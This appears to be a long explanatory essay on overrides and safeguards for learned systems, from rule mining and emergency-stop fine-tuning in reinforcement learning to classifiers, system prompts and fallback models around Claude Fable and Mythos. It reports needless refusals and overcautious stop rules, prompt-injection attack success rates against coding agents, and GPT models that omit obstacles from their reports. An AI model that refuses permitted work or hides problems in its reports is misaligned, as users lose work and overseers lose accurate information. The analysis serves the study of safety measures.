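Patches tend to stay because removing one is visibly risky, while few people notice the drawbacks of keeping it. None of these companies has published a full procedure for retiring patches, so the conditions below are inferred from the three cases.

A patch needs an owner, a named person or team that must decide on a fixed date whether to keep it and justify keeping it. Amazon's records include each case's severity, date and status, which an owner could review, but the published list of fields doesn't include an owner or expiry date.

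It also needs a regular test of the underlying model with the patch switched off, away from customers. For Google Photos, this would mean restoring the ape labels internally and running the classifier on photos of people of every skin tone, taken with their consent, and on photos of apes. The first set would measure the harmful error and the second the use that the block takes away. The same test should run on every new version of the model, because a fault can return after an update. (Engineers can build up such a test set from emergency stops as well as from user complaints.)

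A company should set a numerical threshold for removing the patch in advance. Google might require no errors in 3 million photos of people, which would put the error rate below about one in a million with 95% confidence. It might then restore the labels only for pictures in which a separate detector finds no person. If a company decides that no practical test could justify the risk, it can keep the patch permanently, but it should record that decision and still measure the underlying model, because other products may use the same model without the patch.

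## Using rules and emergency stops to find and repair a policy's faults

Amazon's retraining method starts once customers have reported a fault. Developers can also use an override to find faults that nobody has reported. In the on/off tests on spacecraft and drones, researchers removed a filter to see whether the policy needed it. Developers can do the reverse by adding a rule to a policy that has been running without it. If the policy then earns more reward, it was probably making a mistake that the rule corrects.

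*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, which automates this test. LEGIBLE takes its rules from the policy by finding something the policy does well in one situation, then checks whether the policy does the equivalent elsewhere.

### How LEGIBLE works

The main test environment is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for a pellet, 200 for catching a vulnerable ghost and 500 for finishing the level. The player loses 1 point for each move and 500 for running into a dangerous ghost, which also ends the game.

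1. The trained policy plays 600 games while the program records every state and action.
2. A rule-learning algorithm searches the record for short conditions that predict the policy's choices. A positive rule describes when the policy takes an action. A negative rule describes when it avoids one, which means that the action has the lowest Q-value. The program discards rules that are less than 90% accurate or that apply less than 1% of the time.
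3. A person supplies metamorphic relations, which describe how the right output should change when the input changes. In Pac-Man the relation is a quarter turn, so a rule about going north produces matching rules for east, south and west.
4. The policy plays again with one such family of rules as an override. If the positive rules that apply all prescribe the same action, the system executes it. Otherwise the override masks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the policy takes the best of the rest.
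5. The program compares the average return with and without the rules. A family reveals a weakness if the return is higher and a statistical test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 5%.

Suppose the program finds that the policy avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. Rotating this rule a quarter turn gives a second rule against going east when there is a wall to the east. Pac-Man has a wall to the east, and the policy's Q-values are 12 for east, 11 for south, 9 for west and 8 for north. Without the second rule, the policy chooses east, so Pac-Man stays in place and loses a point. With it, Pac-Man goes south. If the policy wastes 40 moves a game this way, the rule saves about 40 points a game.

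Tappler and colleagues found a fault of this kind in two levels. The mined rule was to avoid moving north when there was a wall to the north and the nearest pellet was in another direction. For other directions, the policies had learned only rules with extra conditions, so they avoided some walls and walked into others. Enforcing rotated versions of the north rule raised the return.

### Results in eleven environments

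The team tested deep Q-networks in six Pac-Man levels and five driving simulations, with five policies in each. In the driving simulations, the relations swapped left and right or applied a rule about one nearby vehicle to the others. For comparison, the team enforced random rules with the same lengths and feature values as the mined rules.

The first two result columns show the share of tests that revealed a weakness. The other columns show the policy's average return on its own, with the most useful rule families combined, and after twice as much training without rules.

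| Environment | Random rules | LEGIBLE | Policy alone | With rules | Double training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1% | 13% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Small, no capsules | 3% | 11% | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 1,371.4 |
| Medium, no capsules | 0% | 9% | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | 789.4 |
| Original | 0% | 16% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Original, no capsules | 3% | 14% | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 796.4 |
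| Highway | 14% | 5% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast | 20% | 12% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 24% | 16% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 0% | 12% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 6% | 11% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The Pac-Man results are more convincing. Random rules almost never helped there, and doubling the training made little difference, so the rotated rules evidently added something the policies had not learned.

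In three of the driving simulations, random rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not suit these tasks, or that the policies generalise well but have other faults. The policies for the two highway tasks were also undertrained, since more training raised their returns by more than half. Many kinds of disturbance may improve a poor policy. The 5% on the ordinary highway task is weak evidence because a 5% threshold can let through about that many useless rules by chance.

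The rules do not change the network, so its faults come back when somebody removes the rules. Tappler and colleagues are looking for ways to train the improvements into the policy, which is also the aim of filter distillation.

### Faults that LEGIBLE cannot find

LEGIBLE needs a good habit to start from. A policy that walks into walls in all four directions has no wall-avoiding rule to mine, so there is nothing to rotate. The same goes for a driving policy that cuts in too closely on both the left and the right, which is consistent as well as dangerous. As *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, puts it in its documentation of the method, metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. (*Gimitest* also cites metamorphic tests of policies from 2022 and 2023, so LEGIBLE was not the first, as its paper claims.)

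The second step excludes rare emergencies, because a rule that applies once in a thousand moves falls below the 1% limit. The last step can miss small faults. In the small Pac-Man level, the average return had a standard error of about 44 points, so the test would probably miss the 40 points in the example above. Faults that don't reduce the reward also go undetected, however often they occur.

If adding a rule leaves the return unchanged, the policy may already follow the rule, or the rule may never have applied. Logging how often the rule changed an action would distinguish these cases.

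Even a long list of mined rules covers only part of what a policy does. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) mined rules from independently trained policies and found that the rule sets overlapped substantially, but the policies chose the same action on new states only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance.

Reading the rules mined from a policy can reveal a fault that enforcing them would not. An appendix to the preprint of *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) compares deep Q-networks with PPO policies, which chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. In the small level, about 80% of the rules from either kind of policy mentioned ghosts, but 60% of the Q-network rules and only 21% of the PPO rules mentioned whether a ghost was vulnerable. The PPO policies had apparently learned to pay attention to ghosts without learning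 which ones were safe to chase. The appendix also reports that enforcing rules does not work well on PPO, so this diagnosis rests on the rules alone.

### What an emergency stop leaves open

LEGIBLE needs a reward function to score each rule. Many robots have no reward function that captures the whole task, but they have a supervisor with a stop button. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study how much a policy can learn from the supervisor's use of that button.

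A stop is evidence that the robot should not have continued, but it doesn't identify a better action. The absence of a stop doesn't mean that the robot was making progress. In one example, a simulated lunar lander is stopped whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid every stop by landing gently or by never going near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF, an earlier method that trains only on avoiding stops, learned to stay in the air.

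How much a policy can learn from stops depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from an expert's, only the expert's policy avoids all stops, but if the supervisor stops only one mistake in one state, almost any policy that avoids that mistake also avoids all stops. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by taking the policies with the fewest stops and comparing the true reward of the best and the worst. When the gap is small, avoiding stops is enough to learn the task.

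### Combining stops with a prior policy

Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), fills the gap with a prior policy, which has usually learned from demonstrations and is useful but flawed. Each step that triggers a stop gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. Training then maximises the discounted sum of:

−(probability of a stop) − ω × (distance from the prior policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight ω sets how strongly the prior constrains the policy.

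For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form. It multiplies the prior's probability for each action by e^(−stop probability / ω) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a lander can descend fast, which always triggers a stop, descend gently or hover. With ω = 0.2, a fast descent is multiplied by e^(−5), or 0.0067:

| Action | Prior | Stops only | Stops and prior |
|---|---|---|---|
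| Descend fast | 50% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Descend gently | 40% | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| Hover | 10% | 49.8% | 19.9% |

The stops rule out the fast descent in both cases. Without the prior, the two remaining actions are equally good. The prior weighted a gentle descent four to one over hovering, and RIFT keeps that weighting.

### What the theory guarantees

The main guarantee is that the new policy will trigger no more stops than the prior. The proof is short. The prior's distance from itself is zero, and the new policy scores at least as well on the combined objective, so:

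stops(new) + ω × distance(new) ≤ stops(prior)

Distance is never negative, so stops(new) cannot exceed stops(prior). It is strictly lower unless the prior already triggers as few stops as possible. This result assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, and that training finds the best policy for the objective, which may not happen with a neural network. RLIF has no such guarantee. It favours random choices rather than the prior's, and if that preference is too strong, it can make stops more frequent.

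A policy can trigger fewer stops without landing any better. If some policy can avoid all stops, then as ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT approaches the stop-free policy closest to the prior. How well that policy does the task depends on how good the prior's preferences are among the actions that don't trigger a stop.

Pronovost and colleagues also derive a condition for moving towards the expert. To a first approximation, a small update does so if this sum over all states and actions is positive:

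stop probability × (how often the learner does this − how often the expert does)

So the stops have to fall mainly on things the learner does more often than the expert does. The researchers stress that arbitrary stops are not guaranteed to improve a policy, and that RIFT is not guaranteed to converge to the expert's policy.

### Tests on a simulated lander

In the experiments, a policy trained on the true reward acted as the supervisor in place of a person. It stopped the learner whenever the learner's action was worse than the supervisor's choice by more than a set amount. The tests covered a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. Pronovost and colleagues measured success with the supervisor switched off, so the scores reflect only the learner's performance.

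RIFT did better than RLIF on the lander at every level of supervision, and the difference was largest when stops were least informative. RLIF showed the same weakness on the running robot, which bounced up and down and moved forward slowly. The next table gives the share of successful landings when the stops were late, missing or false.

| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
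| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Each needed stop missing with 99% probability | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in 80% of good landings | 47% | 92% |
| False stop in 99% of good landings | 59% | 61% |

Missing stops do less damage than false ones. If 99% of stops are missing, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 0.01, but it still discourages the action. A false stop ends the episode, so the learner also loses the data it would have collected afterwards.

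These numbers are encouraging for a simulator, but the lander trained for 2.5 million steps. At 50 steps a second, that is about 14 hours of flight with someone ready to press the button.

### When fine-tuning from stops fails

The prior has to contain information that the stops do not. Pronovost and colleagues tried a prior that had learned only from stops. It landed about half the time, much like the prior from demonstrations, but with it RIFT did almost no better than RLIF. A random prior made the result worse than using no prior. With ω set to 100, the policy stayed close to its prior and did not improve. Otherwise, a value of ω within about a factor of ten of the best one was usually good enough.

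A less obvious failure comes from how the training program records the end of an episode. Since a stop halts the robot, it seems natural to record that nothing follows it:

target = −1

But the policy then loses all future reward at every stop, and this loss outweighs everything else. When the researchers recorded stops this way and set the penalty itself to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops at all costs, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to treat the stop as a break in the recording and include the estimated value of the next state:

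target = −1 + γ × value of the next state

As with proposed and executed actions in the warehouse corridor, a choice about the log changes what the policy learns.

### Diagnosis and repair

LEGIBLE diagnoses a policy's faults but leaves the policy unchanged. It outputs a readable rule, the situations where the policy breaks that rule, and the reward at stake. RIFT changes the policy without identifying the fault, so a developer can see that emergency stops became rarer but has to work out separately what the policy used to do wrong.

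The two methods could be combined, though neither paper tries this. A rule that LEGIBLE has shown to be useful could trigger stops during further training, and enforcing it afterwards would test the repair. If the rule no longer raises the return and rarely changes an action, the policy has probably learned it. The cases could then go into a release gate like Amazon's.

Both methods have trouble with mistakes made well before the damage. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time, no rule about the current action can prevent a crash, and an emergency stop at that point penalises a step where every choice was bad. The value estimates in RIFT can pass the penalty back to earlier steps, but LEGIBLE's rules cover only one step at a time.

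*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards from an unsafe state for the earlier mistake. ReachECO calculates every state the controller could reach. When one is unsafe, it looks for a different action at the previous step. If none helps, it goes back another step and looks for a safe course one step longer. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected groups of states. Kresse and colleagues prefer such local patches because retraining alters the whole policy and can introduce new failures. They repaired controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a simple car. The method needs a model of the system's motion and a controller that assigns one action to each of a finite number of groups of states, which rules out most ordinary neural networks.

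### Bias in intervention data

An override produces data only where somebody expected trouble, as with SafetyNet's intervention log. Pronovost and colleagues ran the lander with hand-written stop rules, one of which covered only its horizontal motion. RIFT learned to avoid those stops, and its remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which that rule did not cover. LEGIBLE has the same limitation because it tests only the relations a person has thought of.

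Rules can also stop good actions. Suppose a learner spends 25% of its time descending fast and 20% descending slowly, and the expert spends 5% and 45%. A rule against fast descents meets the condition for moving towards the expert. An overcautious rule against all descents does not:

fast descents only: 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

all descents: (0.25 − 0.05) + (0.20 − 0.45) = −0.05

Both rules produce the same −1, so the training program cannot distinguish them. This may do little damage in practice. When Pronovost and colleagues used speed rules that also stopped the expert's normal descent, RIFT still learned to land, though it came down more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Slow landings are harmless in a simulator with fuel to spare, but a delivery drone trained with a badly chosen speed limit might run down its battery.

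Enforcing mined rules during training adds a further bias, because the rules change the data used to evaluate them. Suppose a rule matches 90% of a policy's choices. Once an action mask enforces the rule, it matches 100% of the executed actions, so mining the new log will make the rule look perfect. Liu found that constraining training with mined rules improved some runs and damaged others. LEGIBLE avoids this bias by mining a policy that ran without the rules and enforcing them only in tests.

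Developers can measure some of this bias in simulation by letting a random sample of stopped episodes continue. If 70 out of 100 end in a good landing, most of those stops were unnecessary, and training on them as mistakes would teach the policy to copy the supervisor's excessive caution. Developers also need to review a random sample of episodes without stops, because a fault that no rule covers won't trigger one.

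## Language models: scoring the model and the product separately

A chatbot's answer depends on both the language model that writes it and the written instructions, filters and backup models that companies add around that model. Users see only the combined result. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, released one language model under two names with different safeguards. It published test results for both, so anyone can compare the model with the product built on it.

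### One model under two names

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a network responds. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners, starting with organisations that protect critical software. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, because the underlying model is good enough at hacking and biology to help people do serious damage.

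The classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, and the development of frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but developers can choose to have another model answer it.

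The trigger is learned, but the replacement is fixed. Training determines which requests the classifiers flag, while engineers decided in advance what happens to a flagged request. In the apps:

answer = Fable 5's answer if the classifiers raise no flag, otherwise Opus 4.8's answer

This is the fallback switch from the Simplex architecture, except that the policy, the check and the fallback are all neural networks. Only the rule that connects them is hand-written.

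A learned trigger can misfire on requests that no engineer would have put on a list. The day after the launch, a journalist was switched to Opus 4.8 after asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal response.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A count of switches therefore understates their effect. If the classifiers flag only the third message in a conversation of 20, they intervene on 5% of messages, but Opus writes 18 of the 20 answers.

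### Why a system prompt is not a clamp

The app also gives the model a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic uses it to describe how Claude should respond to a person in distress, for example. A system prompt is an instruction to the model, not a clamp on its output. A speed limiter keeps the engine from ever receiving a command of 130 km/h. A road sign with a limit of 100 works only if the driver notices it and obeys. The system prompt is like the sign:

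answer = model(system prompt + conversation)

The prompt is not an override in the sense used for the other systems, because it changes the model's input and not its output. The model still writes every word, and nothing in the prompt checks the answer against the instruction. As with the hot-fixes at Amazon, removing the prompt brings back the old behaviour.

### Three configurations of the same weights

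Anthropic ran the same safety tests on three configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 had neither classifiers nor a system prompt, Fable 5 on the API had classifiers but no system prompt, and Fable 5 in the consumer app had both.

Some tests used single messages in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. A response to a harmful request counted as harmless if it did not help with the harm. Other tests used whole conversations. Another Claude model played the user, with a personality, aims and tactics that Anthropic's experts had specified. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

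| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful messages | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Needless refusals of benign messages | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Child safety, appropriate conversations | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm, harmless responses to single messages | 99.67% | 99.34% | 99.95% |
| Suicide and self-harm, appropriate conversations | 54% | 58% | 96% |

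Adding the classifiers made almost no difference here. The first two columns differ by 0.15 percentage points on harmful messages, which is within the margin of error of about 0.2. This is unsurprising because most of these tests concern subjects that the new classifiers do not cover. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts in a test on a subject they do cover, exploiting flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

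The improvement came in the app, mainly from its system prompt. Harmful responses to single messages fell from 3.06% to 1.49%. The change in the suicide and self-harm conversations was much larger. If Anthropic's margins of error are 95% intervals, the test had about 50 of these conversations, and Fable 5 handled 29 appropriately on the API and 48 in the app. The difference between Mythos 5 (54%) and Fable 5 (58%) on the API would be only two conversations.

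A developer who tested only single messages would have missed this weakness. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only about half of the longer conversations. Part of the gap exists because the conversations were graded more strictly.

The prompt also made the model refuse more often when it had no reason to. For every 10,000 harmful messages, the app gave 157 fewer harmful responses than the API. For every 10,000 benign messages on sensitive subjects, it gave 48 more needless refusals. If such benign messages are more than about three times as common as harmful ones, the added refusals outnumber the harmful responses prevented. Anthropic may still prefer that tradeoff, because a harmful response can do far more damage than a needless refusal.

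A system prompt does not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, behaved appropriately in 92% of the child-safety conversations on the API but only 85% of those in the app. The difference is a little larger than chance would usually produce, and Anthropic does not explain it.

### Faults the prompt covered

Anthropic's experts read the conversations and found several faults in the core model. The company revised the app's system prompt before the launch to address them, but said it still needed to fix some of them through training.

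| Fault in the core model | With the app's prompt | Anthropic's statement on training |
|---|---|---|
| Too much practical guidance on using illegal drugs, offered as harm reduction | Significantly better on single messages | A priority for future releases |
| Agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope | Responded less well to the prompt than other faults | A consideration for future releases |
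| Raising body measurements and calorie counts with people who restrict their eating | Largely mitigated | A consideration for future training |

The results in the middle column differ, as one would expect from an instruction, because the model follows some instructions more reliably than others. A filter that deleted a particular sentence would delete it every time.

For example, the core model may still refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that no longer operates. The app avoids this in normal use because its prompt includes an instruction to refer them to a working one. A developer who builds a health service on the API without a similar instruction could send users to the old helpline. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but each developer has to do it separately.

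The prompt also may not have covered everything the user could read. Fable 5 shows summaries of its reasoning, and in a small number of child-safety tests of the core model, a summary included sensitive text that the final answer had correctly left out. A score based only on the final answer would miss this fault. Anthropic planned further protections for these summaries.

### A worse model with the same app score

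In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model, again under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it gives a cleaner test of the system prompt. These safety evaluations ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so the classifiers could not explain the difference between the API and app results. Anthropic also published new app results for Fable 5.

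| Test | Fable 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5, app | Fable 5.1, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful messages | 96.94% | 94.67% | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Needless refusals of benign messages | 0.01% | 0% | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Child safety, appropriate conversations | 88% | 84% | 98% | 100% |

In the app, the two models look equally safe on single messages, with scores a hundredth of a percentage point apart. On the API, the share of harmful responses rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase of nearly three-quarters. A developer who tracked only the app score would have missed that the underlying model had become less safe, a problem called masking. The drop in child safety on the API is less certain, because its margins of error are 5 and 6 points.

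The fault with drug guidance is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic called training on it a priority in June, but the fault was still there in September. Fable 5.1 scored nearly two points lower than Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, and illegal drugs accounted for most of the difference. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported a slightly lower score than Opus 5, mainly because of drug requests. The prompt had kept the problem small in the app, as Google's block kept a label out of its photo search, but the repeated results suggest that training had not removed the problem.

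The test consists of harmful requests, and Anthropic grades strictly to catch many kinds of failure, so these numbers do not mean that one in 19 answers from Fable 5.1 is dangerous. Many of the responses Anthropic marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail.

Fable 5's app score had also risen since June, from 98.51% to 99.54%, though its weights had not changed. Anthropic attributes differences from earlier reports to routine updates of its evaluations. A newer system prompt could also have contributed, since the API score was 96.94% both times.

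### Blocked questions in outside tests

Independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they could not make Anthropic's comparison. They had to decide what to do with questions that the classifiers blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes their choices.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. For one, Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. For the other, every block counted as a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with blocks counted as wrong. It ranked 2nd by the first method and 94th by the other.

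Neither number is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, but together they set limits on it. If both scores come from the same answers, their difference is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 got right:

93.18% − 55.56% = 37.62%

So the classifiers blocked at least 37.62% of the questions. They blocked at most 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.56 / 62.38) and 100%. Its low score was due much more to frequent blocking than to poor knowledge of science.

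The two methods gave overall Vals Index scores of 75.14% and 74.92%. Few of the tasks in that index can have depended on a fallback answer, so a developer doing this kind of work would hardly notice the classifiers that a chemist would encounter constantly.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks whose results a program can check, produced three scores for Fable 5. Its evaluators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which switches to Opus 4.8 partway through a task if the classifiers flag it.

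| Pass rate | Tasks included | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | Fable 5 did all the work | The model, on tasks that the classifiers left alone |
| 17.6% | Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work | The fallback arrangement, on flagged tasks |
| 22.0% | All tasks | The product that a Claude Code user gets |

On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it scored well above Opus 4.8 (15.8%) and slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (23.8%). GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% over all tasks, so the flagged tasks were probably no harder for it than the others. This suggests that Fable 5's lower score on the flagged tasks came from the switch to a weaker model. Running those tasks on Mythos 5 would test this directly.

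The article's figures are not fully consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but with that share the two partial scores would average 21.0%, not 22.0%. A share of about 15% would give 22.0%, and the article does not explain the difference.

Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8, and published a blended score. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its secret questions.

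### Failures from the fallback model

In June Anthropic ran its safety tests for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) only on Mythos 5. It reasoned that tests on Fable 5 would mix the classifiers' interventions with the model's own behaviour. That is the right choice for measuring the model, but the tests don't cover what happens when a weaker model takes over halfway through a user's task.

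For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its attack tests with the production safeguards on. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) collects the results. In a test with a strong automated attacker, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from that model's responses, and none came from the 2,826 answers Fable 5.1 itself gave.

This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks too. The classifiers filtered the requests it answered and may have removed the most dangerous ones. But there is separate evidence that Opus 4.8 is weaker. In Anthropic's June tests of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a coding agent reads, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Both models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards.

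Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In the equation used for SafetyNet, these answers are failures that the override adds.

The fallback is still useful because a weaker model can do less damage when it complies with a bad request. Anthropic added the classifiers to keep the strongest hacking and biology skills away from the public. On the V8 test, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56, where each flag marks a step towards control of the program. An alignment score counts a bad answer but may not reflect how useful it was to an attacker.

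False alarms can also lower a product's performance on legitimate tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. Paddo points out that hacking was not the purpose of any of these tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for part of the difference.

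### How the safeguards changed through Fable 5.2

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards repeatedly in the months after launch, sometimes without changing the model. It had planned to lower the quality of some answers about developing frontier language models, and wrote that this "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests. Within two days of launch, Anthropic made its first change, which was to have these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as Understanding AI reported. If the reduction had been hidden, outside testers would have had no log entry showing whether the model had answered badly or Anthropic had deliberately made the answer worse.

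Later in June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of US export controls. The model returned on 1 July with another classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users concluded that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmark group established within a day that the weights were the same and that Opus 4.8 was answering the hardest tasks.

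According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company made the biology classifier less strict in August, which cut biology blocks by about 85%. Work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. The change probably made the 55.56% score on GPQA Diamond out of date. If the classifiers had blocked 40% of the questions and the cut applied equally to all of them, they would now block 6%. If Fable 5 answered 93% of the rest correctly, its score with blocks counted as failures would be about 87%, even though the model itself had not changed.

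With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms from the cyber safeguards and let users look for security flaws in source code. It also began to use Opus 5 as the fallback for flagged questions about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 remained the fallback for those about offensive hacking. A product score from before this change therefore describes a different combination of models.

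*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another safeguard, which Anthropic had used since June. After each response, the program prompts Claude to assess the conversation for possible harm and give it a priority for human review. The assessment does not change the answer the user has already received, so it is monitoring rather than an override. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

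A false-positive rate of 1% still produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them and 999 harmless ones. Reviewers can sort such a list by priority, but an automatic block would interrupt nearly 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A model that failed to recognise a harmful request while answering it may also fail when assessing it. Zhang and colleagues use the method alongside other classifiers, and report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

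On 9 November, Anthropic again released one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards and is open only to authorised organisations. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Testers without that access still have to infer the model's abilities from a product that sometimes substitutes another model.

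### Instructions that reduce omissions in Codex

OpenAI reported a prompt fix of its own in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

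Suppose a user asks for a summary of five sales reports and one of the files is missing. If the model summarises the other four without mentioning the missing one, the summary is misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate. An instruction to report missing files may prevent this in Codex. A company that runs the same model in its own software without that instruction should expect such omissions more often than in Codex.

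### The dispute over Claude's election answers

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics in a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

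Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a voter would normally use the app, and Anthropic's own safety tests show that the two can differ a lot. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, any missing safeguards were not the main cause of the errors.

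Anthropic's published election tests cannot settle the matter. In the June evaluation, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.33% of 300 harmful election requests on the API and to all of them in the app. It refused none of the 300 benign requests in either place. But for benign requests, the test measured only whether the model answered, so it would have had the same perfect score if all 300 answers had given the wrong registration deadline.

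For a fair comparison, testers would ask the same version of Claude identical questions through both interfaces on the same day, then check every answer against official election information. They should also record whether web search was on, because a model that relies only on its training data has no information about a polling place that moved last week, however good its safety instructions are.
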